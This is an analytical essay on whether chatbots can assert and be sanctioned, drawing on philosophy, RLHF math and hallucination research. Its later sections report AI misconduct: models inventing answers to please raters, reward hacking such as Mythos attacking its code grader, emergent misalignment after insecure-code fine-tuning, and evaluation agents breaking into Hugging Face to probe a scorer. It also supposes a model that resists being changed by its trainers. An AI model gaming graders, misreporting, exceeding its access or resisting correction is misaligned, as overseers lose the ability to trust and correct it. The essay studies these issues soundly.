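If a court penalises Google for a false AI answer, Google can retrain the model that wrote it. Even without a court ruling, developers routinely use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce fewer of the low-rated kinds. If a low rating counted as a sanction, premise 4 would be wrong, because the model would face a penalty for what it writes.

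### Is a low rating a sanction?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, consider whether an AI system can assert something, as a person does when she tells a friend that the bank is open. In their view, an asserter's output must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction the asserter. A base model fails the first condition because its function is only to continue text. A model fine-tuned for correctness may well meet that condition, but they think nobody can sanction it.

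Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that losing credibility counts as a sanction only if listeners keep track of how credible a speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and the loss is bad for the speaker. Users notice which chatbots get things right, and human ratings shape what a fine-tuned model writes. But a low rating can't be bad for something that has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require consciousness, or at least caring about something, and they see little reason to credit current chatbots with either.

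They compare the chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it would be odd to say they had punished it.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, take the opposite view of training. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning through the norms that people hold one another to when they talk. Arai and Tsugawa say that when people rate a model's answers and the model changes in response, the people are settling what the model ought to say, and negative feedback acts as a sanction. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also describes machines that comply with norms because people sanction them.

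This dispute is partly about what "sanction" means. If a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, then calling a change to a model's weights a sanction assumes that the change is bad for the model, and nobody knows how to check that. There is also a practical difference, which would remain even if chatbots turned out to be conscious.

The reporter who drops her accusation against the charity's treasurer does so because she foresees a lawsuit. Training doesn't require foresight. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a low reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. This is more like replacing a newspaper's careless reporters with careful ones than like threatening a reporter. The stories will improve even if none of the new reporters has ever worried about being fired.

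A reporter who fears a lawsuit can work out that an unfamiliar kind of claim is risky because she is thinking about the risk itself. A model has only the patterns it learned from the answers people happened to rate, so low ratings for false accusations against treasurers may or may not make it careful about accusing surgeons.

But someone who is careful only because she foresees a penalty has no reason to be careful when she expects none. A model shaped without foresight doesn't have this reason to change its behavior. A model that could predict how its trainers would react, preferred not to be changed, and answered accordingly would be much more like the reporter, and closer to meeting Butlin and Viebahn's requirement. But its behavior would also depend on whether it expected its trainers to react. So it isn't obvious that anyone should want training to become a real sanction.

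### Half an assertion

Williams and Bayne place chatbots somewhere between asserting and not asserting. They put them in the same broad category as toddlers, whom they call "proto-asserters", though with a different mix of abilities. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!", but it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and losing credibility isn't really bad for her. She does learn from correction, though, as when someone tells her that the animal she called a dinosaur in her book is a rhinoceros.

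A thermometer also responds to correction, which makes it awkward to treat that response as evidence about chatbots, as proponents of the argument acknowledge. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot also defends, explains and retracts its claims when challenged. But the last few years have shown how easily a model produces the form of a retraction, so this behavior is now weaker evidence than it would be in a child.

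The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever instead propose, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), revising existing theories of assertion to fit machines by abstracting away what is peculiar to humans. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to build this broader theory and then show that it is better than the existing ones.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that chatbots can assert, but for a different reason from Butlin and Viebahn's. A cooperative speaker takes the listener's goal into account and tries to get things right for the listener. Almotahari calls this "discursive respect" and argues that we owe it to anyone who shows it to us. We don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it, and without it they can't make assertions the way people do.

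Someone who thinks that chatbots do take their users' goals into account could also reverse the argument and conclude that we owe chatbots something after all. Still, Almotahari points to something that talk of sanctions misses. A person can care about getting things right for a listener without facing any penalty, and this care is a motive in the sense that matters here because it would remain even if nobody were enforcing the rules.

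### Complaints with no address

If the model can't answer for a false statement, perhaps the company behind it can. Philip Nickel proposed an early version of this idea and compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request even though his daughter makes it.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a company can answer for some of what its chatbot does but not for most of it. He imagines an improved version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that goes on learning after someone buys it. If the user orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the user chocolate. But suppose Alexa tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, which is when it starts in Hong Kong. A friend who made that mistake would owe the user an apology or an excuse. Löhr thinks that Amazon owes neither, because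 it described the product as still learning and none of its engineers could control or predict that sentence. If Alexa kept making such mistakes for a year, the user could complain that Amazon had sold a defective product, which is different from holding Amazon responsible for what Alexa said.

So a chatbot has made a false statement, and nobody owes the listener anything for it. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". It differs from the gap philosophers see when a self-driving car kills someone, because anyone in society may demand an answer for a death, whereas a statement or promise creates a duty to a particular person. He concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do.

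Löhr's example makes the gap look wider than it is, because it depends on a device that keeps learning in the user's home, which most chatbots don't do. The Munich court also treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own content despite the lack of control over single sentences. Löhr could fairly reply that he means a personal duty, not a legal one, but it is hard to see what the user would gain from calling the chatbot responsible. Schlangen (2025), a linguist, said in a keynote talk that a commitment which can't have consequences when broken isn't a commitment. The consequences can be as small as someone's annoyance, but they have to fall on whoever made the commitment. Nothing happens to Alexa if it promises to be more careful about time zones and then isn't.

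Premise 4 therefore still holds. Training changes models, and courts can punish companies, but the model still doesn't have something to lose the way the reporter does. How training affects the habits is a separate question.

### Votes as teaching material

Some of the judgments used in later training began as judgments about people's reputations. Preference models score texts by how much people would like them. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained such models on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on Wikipedia reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change.

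This kind of data fills a gap in ordinary pretraining text, which seldom includes what editors and lawyers struck out. A revert preserves both versions and shows which one the other editors rejected, so the model gets something like a record of the sanction.

Voters reward whatever they like. A Wikipedia editor who reverts an unsourced claim has usually noticed that the source is missing, but someone who upvotes a confident answer on Reddit may have checked nothing and faces no consequences if the answer is wrong.

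In the standard method, as Arai and Tsugawa describe it, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the rankings directly. Others have a language model compare the answers, which takes the judgment one step further from anyone with a reputation of their own. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* raises the question of which people a machine should learn its norms from, and a company that hires annotators has to answer it.

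The reward model's penalty for each comparison is

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ is the score it gives to the answer that the annotator preferred, and r₂ is its score for the other one. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a lawsuit, and the model can't open the file. One answer admits this. The other makes up a plausible summary. If annotators don't open the file either, they might prefer the made-up summary 60% of the time because it looks more helpful. The average penalty is then lowest when the made-up summary scores higher by

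ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The annotators were nearly split, so this difference is small, but reinforcement learning can magnify it. Developers usually maximise the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the made-up summary by e^(0.41/β). The table gives illustrative numbers for two models, one of which started out more honest.

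| β | Odds multiplied by | Made-up summaries if the model started at 20% | If it started at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 49% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% | 54% |

Inherited habits help by setting the model's starting point. The model that began with a strong habit of admitting failure mostly keeps it when β is 0.3. But when β is 0.1, a slight preference among annotators who never looked at the file leads both models to usually make things up.

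The same arithmetic can also work in the user's favour. If 60% of annotators had preferred the honest answer, a β of 0.1 would have cut made-up summaries from 20% to about 0.4%. Real training runs stop well short of the theoretical solution and cover thousands of kinds of prompt at once, so they are unlikely to produce these exact figures. But the figures suggest that it matters a great deal who rates the answers and whether they have time to check them.

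A model can learn to state falsehoods without intending to deceive anyone. *Truthful AI* (2021) explains that it only has to produce a range of plausible falsehoods and learn which kinds score well, while the people scoring them don't realise they are false. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar puts courtesy to the user, who wanted an answer, ahead of truth. The paper treats this as a general result of training on human feedback, which seems too strong, since the result depends on whether the annotators can spot the falsehood.

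Annotators are also an audience, and a chatbot's answers shift towards their views, much as people's opinions shifted in Tetlock's experiment when they knew who they would be talking to.

### Errors in a perfectly honest corpus

Later training does not cause every falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that a base model would make false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. This weakens the hopeful version of the accountability argument, because even a corpus written entirely by scrupulous people would not be enough to prevent false statements.

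"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. It proves that a model's rate of false statements is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which the same model would mislabel statements in the easier task. Where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, a model labels statements well and makes few errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned.

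For facts like these, the error rate depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays do, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The precise version, for a simplified setting in which every question has one randomly chosen right answer, holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If s is 0.2, E is 364 wrong dates, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18%.

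Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the right season.

As with fabricated citations, the training text rarely shows what its writers didn't know. An obituary writer who can't find a date of birth, for example, leaves it out. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model needn't make errors such as inventing the date. A model that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong. But pretraining rewards predicting human text, and such a model would do that very badly. Later training therefore mostly has to add the habit of admitting ignorance.

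Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences reduces some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Annotators are likely to know the right answer in those cases.

### Exams that reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing scores 0.1 points on average. Saying "I don't know" always scores zero, so it never gives a better average score than guessing.

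If two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess right on a quarter of the rest, the one that responds "I don't know" to the rest scores 60, and the one that always guesses scores 70. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it gave 30 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate "I don't know" below a decent answer that includes some made-up details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks and extends it to reward models, which it says can favour confident, wordy answers over accurate ones.

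People take exams like this too, but Kalai and colleagues remark that they learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks". Anyone who makes up birthdays at work will soon be embarrassed. This is the accountability argument, though the researchers were writing about statistics. A model inherits text from people who have been embarrassed in this way, and then its developers give it the same kind of exam.

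The best evidence that later training undoes something comes from OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The −log p penalty is large when a model is confident and wrong on any text, so the base model's calibration should not be credited to accountable authors. The figures also cover only one model, from 2023.

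In their argument about benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues also assume that developers train their models to do well on the most widely watched tests. They need this assumption because a benchmark measures a model after training and isn't itself the reward. It is easy to believe, since companies publicize benchmark scores when they announce new models, but they don't prove it.

### A fine for wrong answers

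Their proposed remedy is to take points away for mistakes. Someone sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p gets, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 at this point, which looks like a slip.) A model that is 60% sure and answers anyway then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it does better to say "I don't know" and take the zero.

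| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Some American and Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, or have done so in the past. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in the instructions for each question and added to the benchmarks that developers already care about. They think another specialised test for made-up answers would have too little influence beside those benchmarks.

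Under the reporter's rule, a penalty like this is an almost ideal form of accountability, because the grader catches every mistake (q is 1) and penalises only mistakes. The politicians and advertisers in the earlier studies could stay out of trouble by being vague or agreeable, but neither tactic would earn a point here.

One difficulty is that the grader needs an answer key. One exists for birthdays but not for a new accusation against a charity's treasurer, which is where carelessness does the most damage. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect a mistake's real-life harm, but that this harm varies too much between problems and users for such a penalty to be practical.

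Putting the penalty in the instructions worries me less as a matter of fairness than as a matter of habit-forming.

Users don't normally say that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could learn another conditional policy, holding back when the prompt states a penalty and guessing as freely as before when it doesn't. Testers could check for this by leaving the penalty out of the prompt and counting the wrong answers.

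### Bad code and bad character

Besides encouraging models to guess and please, later training can do damage well outside the subject it covers. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished chat models on examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models then wrote insecure code, but also behaved in toxic and troubling ways when people asked about other things. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

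This effect didn't appear in the controls, when models were trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as material for a computer security class. So the security holes alone can't explain the effect.

This fits the persona selection model, because insecure code suggests a malicious author when someone slips it into a stranger's program, but a teacher when someone writes it for students.

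A little arithmetic shows how weak evidence can add up. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% chance that the assistant is malicious, and each insecure example is only 1% likelier to come from a malicious assistant than from a decent one. After 1,000 examples, the odds have grown by a factor of

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

and the chance that the assistant is malicious is now about 95%. If the educational framing makes the examples equally likely from either kind of assistant, the factor is 1 and the chance stays at 0.1%. Real training doesn't treat examples as independent pieces of evidence, so this is a cartoon, but it does show why a dataset with nothing openly hateful in it could change a model's character.

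The experiment shows that later training can undo earlier good conduct. But the models were finished chatbots that had already been through training meant to make them safe, so it is unclear how much of that conduct came from accountable authors in pretraining and how much from the developers.

Minder and colleagues' experiment is more directly relevant to pretraining. After later training in a different voice, their models showed little of the benefit from the pretraining comments, even though nobody had trained them to behave badly.

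### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. A bluff that pleases an annotator is a mild example, and Mythos's attack on the program that graded its code is a more serious one. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that models that learn to reward hack can also start to misbehave in other ways, as Betley and colleagues found with models trained to write insecure code.

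Reward hacking may be a worse problem for developers than insecure code in the training data, because it can happen without anyone choosing bad examples. A developer can find insecure code by looking through the dataset, but in reward hacking the model comes up with the cheating itself, and the reward then reinforces it.

People who write about cheats mostly disapprove of them, and tend to describe them as liars and bad colleagues too. If a model learned from such writing that cheating goes with other vices, rewarding it for cheating would encourage those vices as well, and the disapproval of accountable authors would have made the model's behavior worse. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by changing how the pretraining text describes people who cheat.

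The educational control suggests that training instructions could limit the damage by openly allowing the model to exploit the grader. Exploiting it would then no longer be evidence that the assistant is dishonest. The model would still learn to exploit graders, so fixing the grader is better where someone has noticed the flaw.

Developers also have to find the misconduct before they can fix it, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. For example, a model in *Story Imprinting* gave harmful advice only to rude users, so a polite tester would have missed the problem.

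In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and published a report in August. It judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This is what one might expect from models trained to chase scores, but the cause is not established. The evaluation also called for hacking, and its barriers turned out to be too weak. Either of those could have mattered more than any habit from training. Betley and colleagues could attribute their result to the insecure code because they had also trained models on secure code and compared the two, but investigators of a break-in have no second set of agents to compare.
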